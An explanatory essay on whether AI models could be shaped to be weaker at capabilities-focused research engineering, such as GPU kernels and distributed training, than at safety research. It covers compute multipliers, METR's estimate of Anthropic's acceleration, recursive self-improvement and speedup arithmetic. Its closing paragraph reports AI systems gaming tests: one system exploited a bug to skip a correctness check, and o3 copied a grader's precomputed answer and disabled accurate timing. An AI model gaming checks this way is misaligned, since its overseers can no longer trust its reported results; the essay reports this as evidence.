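# Research engineering skills that speed AI capabilities more than AI safety

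## What research engineering is and why some people want models to be worse at it

Research engineering means building, running and speeding up the code and computer systems that machine-learning experiments need. Making a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes a long series of these experiments, and its developers spend much of their time on software. Since about 2025, the models have taken over a growing share of that software work. Some researchers worry that this help contributes more to making models stronger than to making them safe, and they have asked whether developers could deliberately build models that are bad at research engineering.

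### One model from idea to release

A company building a new model first needs text. Engineers collect trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind the model should see. Nobody can read that much, so programs do the sorting. The skill at this stage is writing data pipelines that can process it all without breaking down or throwing away good material.

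Someone also has to choose the neural network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are and how information passes between them. Theory gives only rough guidance, and a bad choice is expensive on a large model, so researchers first train and compare many small models, each at a tiny fraction of the cost of the real one. They vary the architecture, the data and the hyperparameters, which are settings that people fix before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers). Then they plot performance against computation and extend the curve to the scale they can afford. This takes skill in designing experiments and a lot of patience with tuning.

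In the large training run that comes next, thousands of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or something similar, work on one model for weeks or months. The model is too big for a single chip, so engineers use distributed training, which splits the model and its data across the chips. They try to keep each chip from sitting idle while it waits for results from the others. Each chip does its arithmetic by running kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying matrices. A faster kernel shortens every step of the run. Chips also fail, so the system has to save its progress and recover.

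A pretrained model can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, engineers make it a better one by training it further on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Someone has to build the tasks and the scorers. Much of the work on making models honest, or unwilling to help with crimes, also happens during post-training and uses the same tools.

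The last stage is serving, which means running the finished model for customers. Kernels matter here too because they largely set the price of an answer, and the company has to get its model working on whatever chips it can buy. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave investors an example in a November 2026 video that the software developer Willison (2026) transcribed. Moving to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, according to co-founder Tom Brown, the company's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help, and Claude wrote or adapted nearly all of the kernels. Brown had a reason to exaggerate because he was selling shares, but his claim is specific.

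### Capabilities research, safety research and the overlap

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI models more capable, or cheaper to train and run. Safety research, a large part of which many writers call "alignment" research, aims mainly to make models behave as intended, or to understand, test and monitor them. These definitions are based on aim because the same work often serves both purposes. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as a safety technique, and it also helped turn language models into products that people pay for. Methods for reading a model's internal workings can expose a hidden flaw and also help improve the model's performance.

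The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who looked for properties that would separate alignment research from capabilities research in *Defining alignment research*, accepted that a lot of research inevitably has both uses. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay on what AI-assisted safety work might get wrong, goes further and treats most research as dual-use in practice. *What just happened?*, a critical look back at the alignment community, argues that "differentially advancing alignment" is so hard to distinguish from other goals that it gave people inside AI companies room to deceive themselves about why they did the work. A lab deciding which "capabilities" skills to weaken in its models would face the same temptation.

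A model's skill profile is how strong it is at each of many skills, as distinct from its overall level. Two models might have the same average score even though one writes excellent kernels but judges evidence badly and the other does the reverse. Shaping means deliberately making a model weaker or stronger at chosen skills. How far shaping can go depends on separability, the degree to which one skill can be weakened without weakening another.

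### Compute multipliers

Much of what capabilities researchers look for can be measured by how much it reduces the compute needed to train a given model. An improvement of this kind is called a compute multiplier. In the investor video that Willison transcribed, Brown gave the example of a model that needs 100 units of compute to train. With a 4x multiplier, the company can train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

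Brown's "total effective compute" is the physical capacity times all the multipliers found so far:

effective compute = physical compute × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ …

These gains multiply. If a company already has a 4x gain from a better architecture and then finds a 1.5x gain from cleaner data, it has a 6x gain in total, and the second discovery is worth as much as buying 50% more chips. Real improvements can overlap, which makes the total smaller. Multipliers can come from any of the stages above. Brown also told investors that Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself", so that the number of multipliers grows faster and faster.

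The main reason anyone would want a model to be a worse engineer is that models could speed up the search for multipliers. Each generation would then help to make the next one sooner, and the next one would be a better helper. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) describes scenarios where the loop takes hold strongly as the most frightening, because working out how to build a far more capable system safely might require a lot of work in little time.

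### How fast the loop already runs

The best outside evidence is an assessment of one company, Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

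The public part of the argument depends on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025, and the comparison produced several figures that measure different things.

| Progress compared with the earlier rate | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Main analysis of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
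| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same comparison under other choices of method |
| 1.4 times | Models from all developers included |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on unpublished evidence |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models, and that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. Members of the METR team also disagreed about the overall figure. The estimate also depends on which unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7.

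AI's share of the speedup is harder to estimate. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In Brinsa's account, one researcher said that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, and that staff now test far more ideas with AI help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

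A decent rival explanation is that Anthropic's doubling was a one-time gain from training models to reason at length before answering. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, that OpenAI's models had a very similar break in trend in 2024. Their rate of progress roughly doubled when the company began this kind of training, at a time when AI coding help was too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models might have made the same gain a year or so later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* somewhat supports this, since three of the four measures it examined showed acceleration and reasoning models seemed to drive it. METR's view of late 2025 is also compatible with this explanation. Settling the question would require evidence on why progress has stayed fast since then, and that evidence is mostly secret.

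Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and explained that it wanted to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". A leaked compute multiplier would do that. But the redactions mean that outsiders can roughly check the benchmark trend but not the 80 percent figure. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which bears directly on shaping, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The assessment therefore includes a figure for how much faster models are improving, but doesn't show whether safety research had a similar share of the resources.

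In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What a doubling means for the engineers

If AI has really doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

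Capabilities grow through both physical compute and multipliers, and only the multipliers have sped up. The two contributions add when growth is measured in orders of magnitude. If each used to contribute one unit a year, and total growth doubles from two to four while compute still contributes one, multipliers must now contribute three, a threefold increase. If multipliers had originally contributed twice as much as compute, the same doubling would require a 2.5-fold increase in their contribution. Cotra estimates the increase at 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because so much is uncertain.

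Researchers also need compute to test their ideas for finding a multiplier. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of experiment compute. With compute held fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are found, which further raises the labor required. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is a tenfold increase in labor.

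Other evidence also suggests a speedup but doesn't settle how large it is. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic staff put their own speedup at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code would still imply more than twice the research output, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agreed. The calculation also makes the large assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Even if the tenfold figure is wrong, there is a case for shaping as long as models do a substantial part of the engineering behind new models, and the evidence that they do is fairly good.

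### The question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying idea "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could still affect how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore argued that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For instance, he wanted defenses against nanotechnology to be in place before many independent powers could attack with it.

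Bostrom had whole technologies in mind. In AI research, the capabilities work to slow down and the safety work to speed up may both depend on skills within a single model. Can a developer make a model that is bad at capabilities engineering but still good at safety research?

Some people think that training models to be worse at research engineering could slow capabilities work more than safety work, because the two rely on different skills. David Africa argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague worries into precise questions and judging which directions matter, not technical execution. If so, a model that lost some engineering skill would lose little of what safety research most lacks. But on Africa's account, execution has stopped being the bottleneck because AI does so much of it, and Africa doesn't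 expect AI to replace the human judgement within 18 months. Without their engineering skill, today's models might have much less to offer a safety team.

Others would leave the skills alone and restrict their use. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 by limiting Claude Fable 5's help with frontier model development, but soon backed down after protests. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected at the time that the restriction fell on the wrong people. He argued that the leading lab should bar itself from using its best model for frontier research while everyone else keeps access. Brinton similarly proposed in *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026) that labs use only publicly released models for their internal research.

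A third camp doubts that the skills that speed capabilities can be separated from those that speed safety. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position*, an older forum post, argues that alignment researchers need to understand how powerful AI works, and that capabilities research is how people learn this. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* reaches a similar conclusion from a different concern, that AI will produce safety work that looks convincing but is wrong. If that is the most likely way to fail, a weaker research assistant could make things worse.

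The remaining answer is to strengthen safety skills and leave capabilities skills as they are. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) observes that labs improve what they can score and have plenty of capabilities tasks that produce a numerical score, so safety researchers should build more such tasks of their own. In the discussion under *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, one supporter of this approach accepts that it has some side effects on capabilities. A deeper difficulty is that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. Carlsmith thought this very possible in a reply to a comment on the essay about automating alignment research, and partly for that reason called restraint on capabilities extremely important. If capabilities research is easier to automate, better safety benchmarks would help, but the gap between capabilities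 and safety could still widen.

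## How to score a skill by what it adds to capabilities and to safety

All of these positions depend on guesses about how much a particular skill helps capabilities research and safety research. A few estimates and some arithmetic make those guesses explicit enough to argue about.

### The speedup formula

Start by listing a team's tasks and how long each would take without AI help. Mark the ones that need the skill in question, such as writing kernels. Their share of the total working time is f. Then estimate k, the number of times faster a model makes those tasks. If the rest of the work continues at its old pace, the team's overall speedup is

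speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

The denominator is the time the same work now takes, as a fraction of the time it took before. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a whole machine speeds up when one part gets faster.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model makes the marked tasks five times as fast. A capabilities team that spends 40 percent of its time on them would need 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68 of the old time, so it would work 1.47 times as fast. A safety team that spends 10 percent of its time on them would need 0.92 of the old time and work 1.09 times as fast. Even if the model made the marked tasks instant, the teams would work only 1.67 and 1.11 times as fast, because their other work would take as long as before.

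If the developer then removes the skill from the model, the capabilities team loses 32 percent of its speed and the safety team loses 8 percent. Each loss is f × (1 − 1/k), so the four-to-one ratio comes entirely from the shares of work. A better or worse model would change both losses but not their ratio.

Both inputs are easy to get wrong. With AI help, the capabilities team in the example spends only 12 percent of its time on the marked tasks, so taking f from current timesheets would badly underrate the skill. The estimate of k depends on what people are asked to compare. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes how much slower last week's work would have been without AI from how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything, to make up for losing it. The second number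 is usually smaller, because people give AI a lot of low-value work that they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's spring 2026 staff survey suggested a fourfold gain in productivity, while Greenblatt's low-confidence guess was a factor of about 1.55 for the whole job and 1.75 for research engineering.

The four-to-one ratio also assumes that the model helps with nothing else. If the model also makes all the other work three times faster, removing the skill slows the capabilities team by 53 percent and the safety team by 20 percent. The ratio falls to 2.7, and the safety team's slowdown more than doubles. As models improve at everything else, deliberately leaving out a skill slows both teams more.

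### What an eightfold rise in code implies

The formula also assumes that a team keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but people tend to do more of a task once it takes less time. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do, and substitutes when σ is above 1. The case σ = 1 is called Cobb-Douglas, and there the speedup is k raised to the power f.

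The formula above is the σ = 0 case, the most cautious of the three in this table. The teams are the same as before.

| How tasks combine | Capabilities team (f = 0.4, k = 5) | Safety team (f = 0.1, k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, σ = 0 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| Cobb-Douglas, σ = 1 | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Substitutes, σ = 2 | 2.60 | 1.40 |

In July 2026, Kwa used the same family of formulas to estimate the research gain from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

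The estimate hardly changes with σ, moving only from 2.75 to 2.91 between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2. If code and other work are complements, researchers shift their time away from coding, so to produce eight times as much code they must write it much faster. At σ = 0.5, they must write 23 times as much code per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code and other work are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding and need a much smaller speedup per hour. Code and other work can't be required in fixed proportions, because code output could then at most double. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, and the final best guess was about 2.5.

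The eightfold rise in code may overstate how much more useful work people did. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's range to about 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. People may also spend more time coding than is good for their research because coding has become fun.

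These problems compound. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is about 2.7-fold and the Cobb-Douglas answer drops to 1.6. The assumption that coding takes half of working time is roughly the median of what people told Kwa was reasonable, not a measurement, and a true share of a third would by itself lower the answer to exactly 2. The method is good, but "over two" is less secure than its stability across σ suggests. The code count also averages over everyone at Anthropic who merged code. Comparing capabilities and safety would require the same figure for its safety teams, which nobody has published.

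### Needing a skill and gaining from its product

A safety team that never writes kernels may still depend on them every day. When someone else makes those kernels faster, each experiment takes less time on the same chips, so the team can run more experiments. The formula gives such a team f = 0 and a speedup of 1, which is wrong.

To fix this, treat research output as a function of labor and compute, as Cotra does. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt gives labor slightly more weight:

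rate of research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents are rough, and Greenblatt finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. In this model, making staff four times faster makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times faster. Overall AI progress becomes only about 1.75 times faster, because roughly a third of it comes from larger training runs.

For the two illustrative teams, the labor saved on their own tasks raises research output by 24 percent for the capabilities team and 5 percent for the safety team. If the model's new kernels also make every experiment 25 percent faster, each team's output rises by another 11 percent, for total gains of 37 and 16 percent. The capabilities team's gain is then a little over twice the safety team's, down from about five times.

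That treats both teams as equally dependent on compute, but one may use far more compute than the other. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips. Their example disclosure allocates 64 percent to capabilities research and 4 percent to other research. With that split, making kernels 25 percent faster would give capabilities research the equivalent of 16 more percentage points of compute and other research one more. A real split would be better than an example, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the company now reports.

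Faster kernels also benefit capabilities teams a second time, by making the final training run cheaper or letting the company train a larger model for the same money. The only comparable benefit safety teams get from that run is a stronger model to study. Counting the product therefore weakens the case for targeting kernel-writing, but by less than you would conclude from the equal 11 percent.

### Whether compute holds research back

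How much either team gains depends on what it is short of. Suppose labor and compute matter equally, and AI multiplies a team's labor by ten while its compute stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 2, output grows by a factor of 4.3. The factor falls to 3.2 at σ = 1 and 1.8 at σ = 0.5, where no amount of extra labor could more than double output. At σ = 0, output doesn't grow at all.

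This can reverse the ranking of skills. A team that is badly short of compute gains little from a model that writes experiment code quickly, since the finished code has to wait for chips, but it gains a lot from better kernels. The reverse is true for a team that is short of people or good questions. Weakening kernel-writing therefore makes the most sense when the capabilities team is short of compute and the safety team is short of research judgement, which is roughly how Africa describes the safety side. If the safety team is the one short of compute, weakening the skill could hurt that team more.

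Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave a σ of about 2.6, meaning easy substitution. They then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Those experiments got more expensive as the models grew, and σ came out at about zero, meaning a hard bottleneck. Neither result deserves much weight by itself, because both come from 27 data points and assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024.

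Faster kernels speed up both research runs and the final training run. In the version with near-frontier experiments, if the company uses the saved compute to train a bigger model, the experiments it wants get bigger too, and it can run no more of them than before. Predicting large runs from small ones would help. If a run at a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the company can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. Making such predictions takes good experimental design, which safety researchers also need.

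More recent work leans towards the view that compute matters a great deal but won't stop progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. Counting those extra chips separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's speedup from METR's figure of 80 percent to less than half. Safety researchers who get faster don't automatically receive more chips, since someone else decides their budget. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

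Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe recursive self-improvement as a loop from models to algorithms and back. Each link in the loop is the percentage change in one thing caused by a one percent change in the one before, and the loop's strength is the product of its links. They calculate that progress would accelerate without more staff or chips if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, and rising. Because the links multiply, weakening any one weakens the whole loop, so shaping wouldn't have to remove most of AI's help to make a difference. Both percentages are too uncertain to say how much would be enough.

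### Where past gains came from

Which skills matter most also depends on what kind of work produces compute multipliers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

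Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, puts the rate at about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times, but it tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and it includes post-training.

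In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which changes were responsible for that progress. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text with the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over an older design, but the components together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement because their gains overlapped.

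The large gains came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The other was a better division of compute between a bigger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352 and the better division of compute for a factor of 3.7, together 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

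They conclude that future progress may depend more on new architectures than on refining old ones. If so, weakening a model's routine engineering would remove the smaller part of what it could contribute. I don't think their evidence supports the conclusion in that simple form, for several reasons.

One of the two big changes was careful engineering. The earlier rule for dividing compute came from a 2020 paper led by the same Jared Kaplan, and it was off partly because the test models were small and the paper didn't count all of their parameters. Researchers fixed it by measuring better, without needing a new idea about how networks learn. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as the one big exception in a history of roughly optimal hyperparameters. Good tuning therefore shows up as almost no progress in these studies, even though a new model would be much worse without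 it.

Rare ideas also need routine engineering before anyone can recognize their value. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement whose benefit grows with scale can look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. Someone then has to build and pay for a larger test, which efficient kernels and distributed training make cheaper.

Kernels barely feature in the 88 percent figure because the study counts arithmetic operations. A kernel that does the same arithmetic in half the time can save a company a great deal of money, but the study gives it no credit. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023, and it has no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026) partly fill the gap on data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they trained combinations of each year's public model recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave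 a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Their runs were small and their benchmarks fairly easy. Their recipes also start after the transformer arrived, so the result doesn't rule out a large gain from that switch. Still, it suggests that data pipelines deserve a higher score than their reputation as routine work would give them.

People also disagree about how much scale-dependence matters over short periods. If compute stopped growing, improvements that rely on growth would be worth less, and the loop between models and research would weaken. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare new algorithms with those of a few months or a year earlier, and compute doesn't grow very much in that time. In Davidson's made-up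 example, a measured threefold gain shrinks to 2.5-fold when compute is held fixed. This argument seems fair for ordinary improvements, but it applies less well to the next change as large as the transformer.

### A scoring sheet

Four questions cover most of what the formula leaves out. A total score would be misleading, because one bad answer can cancel good answers to the rest.

| Question | What to estimate | Favors weakening the skill if |
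|---|---|---|
| Share of work | f and k for each team, with f measured as if there were no AI help | f is several times higher for capabilities teams |
| Bottleneck | What each team is short of: people, compute, data or judgement | The skill relieves a shortage mainly on the capabilities side |
| Shared benefit | How much safety teams gain from the product without using the skill | They gain little |
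| Other sources | The best speedup available from other models, new staff or existing software | Capabilities teams can't easily replace the skill |

Removing a skill from a model slows a capabilities team less if the team can get the skill elsewhere. Suppose the developer removes a skill worth k = 5, but a rival's model offers k = 4. The illustrative capabilities team now needs 0.70 of its original time instead of 0.68, so it loses 3 percent of its speed, compared with 32 percent if it had no substitute. A large AI company can also hire kernel engineers, which a small safety nonprofit usually can't afford. When hiring can replace a skill, weakening the model could slow safety research more than capabilities research.

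## GPU kernels and distributed training

Kernel-writing and distributed training look like easy choices by the first question on that sheet, because capabilities teams spend a lot of time on both and few safety researchers have ever written a kernel. The other three questions are harder because the answers depend on what the work involves and who ends up using the result.

### Why fast chips spend so much time waiting

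A GPU stores data in several kinds of memory. The largest, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sits next to the processor and holds the model. The processor contains a much smaller memory for the data it is working on, and even smaller and faster registers that feed the arithmetic units directly. A kernel has to load its inputs from HBM, do the arithmetic and write the results back.

Arithmetic is now far faster than this traffic. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, give figures for AMD's MI455X, one of the newest AI chips. It can do up to 20 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but it can read only 23.3 trillion bytes a second from its 432 gigabytes of HBM. Dividing one by the other gives the chip's balance point:

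(20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) / (23.3 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 860 operations per byte

A kernel that does fewer than 860 operations per byte it moves can't keep the arithmetic units busy, however well it's written. For Nvidia's competing Rubin chip, the threshold is about 800.

Large matrix multiplications easily exceed this threshold. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and moves at least 3n² bytes (two matrices in and one out, at one byte per number), so the ratio is 2n/3 operations per byte, or about 5,500 when n is 8,192.

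A GPU leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused when it writes an answer for a single user. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), it has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a typical model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, this takes 3 milliseconds on an MI455X. The arithmetic, two operations per parameter, takes 0.007 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Companies get around this by answering hundreds of users at once, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them.

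### How engineers speed up a kernel

An engineer starts by measuring how long the kernel takes and calculating the fastest possible time from the amount of arithmetic and data. If the gap is large, the engineer might close it by cutting the matrices into tiles that fit in the processor's on-chip memory, fetching the next tile while the current one is in use, or storing the numbers in fewer bits. The engineer then checks that the answers are still right, measures again and makes another attempt.

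Fusing operations helps in a different way, by reducing the amount of data moved. For example, a layer might scale a billion 16-bit numbers, add a constant to each and set the negative results to zero. Three separate kernels would each read 2 gigabytes and write 2, moving 12 in total. A fused kernel does all three steps while the numbers are on the processor, so it moves only 4. On the MI455X, the minimum time falls from 0.52 to 0.17 milliseconds, although the arithmetic is the same.

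The best-known example is FlashAttention, which Dao, Fu and colleagues published in 2022. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from the others. The model computes a score for every pair of tokens, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1 with a function called softmax, and uses those weights to average the tokens' "value" vectors. A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million scores in every attention head, and a large model has many heads. Ordinary code wrote all these scores to HBM and read them back, more than once.

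FlashAttention fuses these steps even though softmax divides by a sum over the whole row. It goes through the row in blocks and keeps the largest score so far, m; a running sum ℓ of the exponentials e^(score − m); and a running total o of the value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential. When a new block raises the maximum to m′, the kernel multiplies ℓ and o by e^(m − m′) before adding the new terms. After the last block, o/ℓ equals the output of ordinary attention, and the kernel has never written the full table of scores to the GPU's main memory.

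During training, FlashAttention recomputes attention scores when it needs them again. In the paper's test on a GPT-2 model, this increased the number of operations from 67 to 75 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time dropped from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The code was public, and standard libraries such as PyTorch now include versions of it.

### One model on many chips

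Training a model takes much more memory than storing it. The usual method mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and uses Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each parameter. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient (which tells the optimizer how to adjust it), 4 for a more precise copy of the value and 8 for the averages. That adds up to 16 bytes, or 1.12 terabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Three MI455X chips could just hold this, but training also has to store activations, the intermediate results the network computes as it processes text.

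Time is the bigger problem. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens requires 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A single MI455X running at 40 percent of its peak speed would take 25 years.

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Each chip has a copy of the model and works on different text, and the chips average their gradients after every step. With the usual method of averaging, each chip sends about 280 gigabytes here, twice the size of the gradients. According to Shan and colleagues' figures, an MI455X can send 1.8 terabytes a second to the other 71 chips in its rack but only 0.2 to chips elsewhere. The exchange therefore adds at least 0.16 seconds to each step inside a rack and 1.4 seconds between racks, unless the chips can do it while they calculate. Since a full copy doesn't fit on one chip,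 engineers usually give each chip a slice of those 16 bytes per parameter and have it fetch other slices as needed, which adds communication.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips combine their partial results several times in every layer. Engineers usually keep these chips inside one rack because combining the results requires fast links.

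Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. One group of chips might run the first ten layers, then pass its activations to the next group. This needs far less communication, but the later groups are idle at the start of a step and the earlier ones are idle at the end. If there are p groups and engineers cut each batch of text into m pieces, the idle share is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). Eight groups are idle 47 percent of the time with eight pieces and 18 percent with 32. Big runs combine all three methods, and the best mixture depends on the model, the chip and the network.

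Failures also interrupt large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's training run on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Saving progress more often reduces the work lost to each failure but takes more time. A standard approximation for the best interval between saves is √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). If saving takes 30 seconds, Meta's failure rate implies a save every 14 minutes, and saving and repeating lost work would take up about 7 percent of the run. With ten times as many chips, each failing at the same rate, that share would rise to 23 percent, so larger clusters need faster ways to save and recover.

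### What the kernel scores mean

In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests keep the best ones. It found a better way to divide matrices into tiles for a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. If both figures are right, the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time. Still, 1 percent of a frontier training run is a lot of money. Google also said the work took days of automated experiments, where engineers had needed months.

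*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could speed up 250 pieces of PyTorch code. The best models at the time matched the standard version in fewer than 20 percent of cases.

Large reported speedups from that period often turned out to be false. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system whose kernels supposedly ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary ones. Users soon found that one kernel with an advertised 150-fold speedup was about three times slower. The system had exploited a memory bug in the test code that let it avoid the correctness check. A few months later, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model had searched the running program for an answer the grader had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate.

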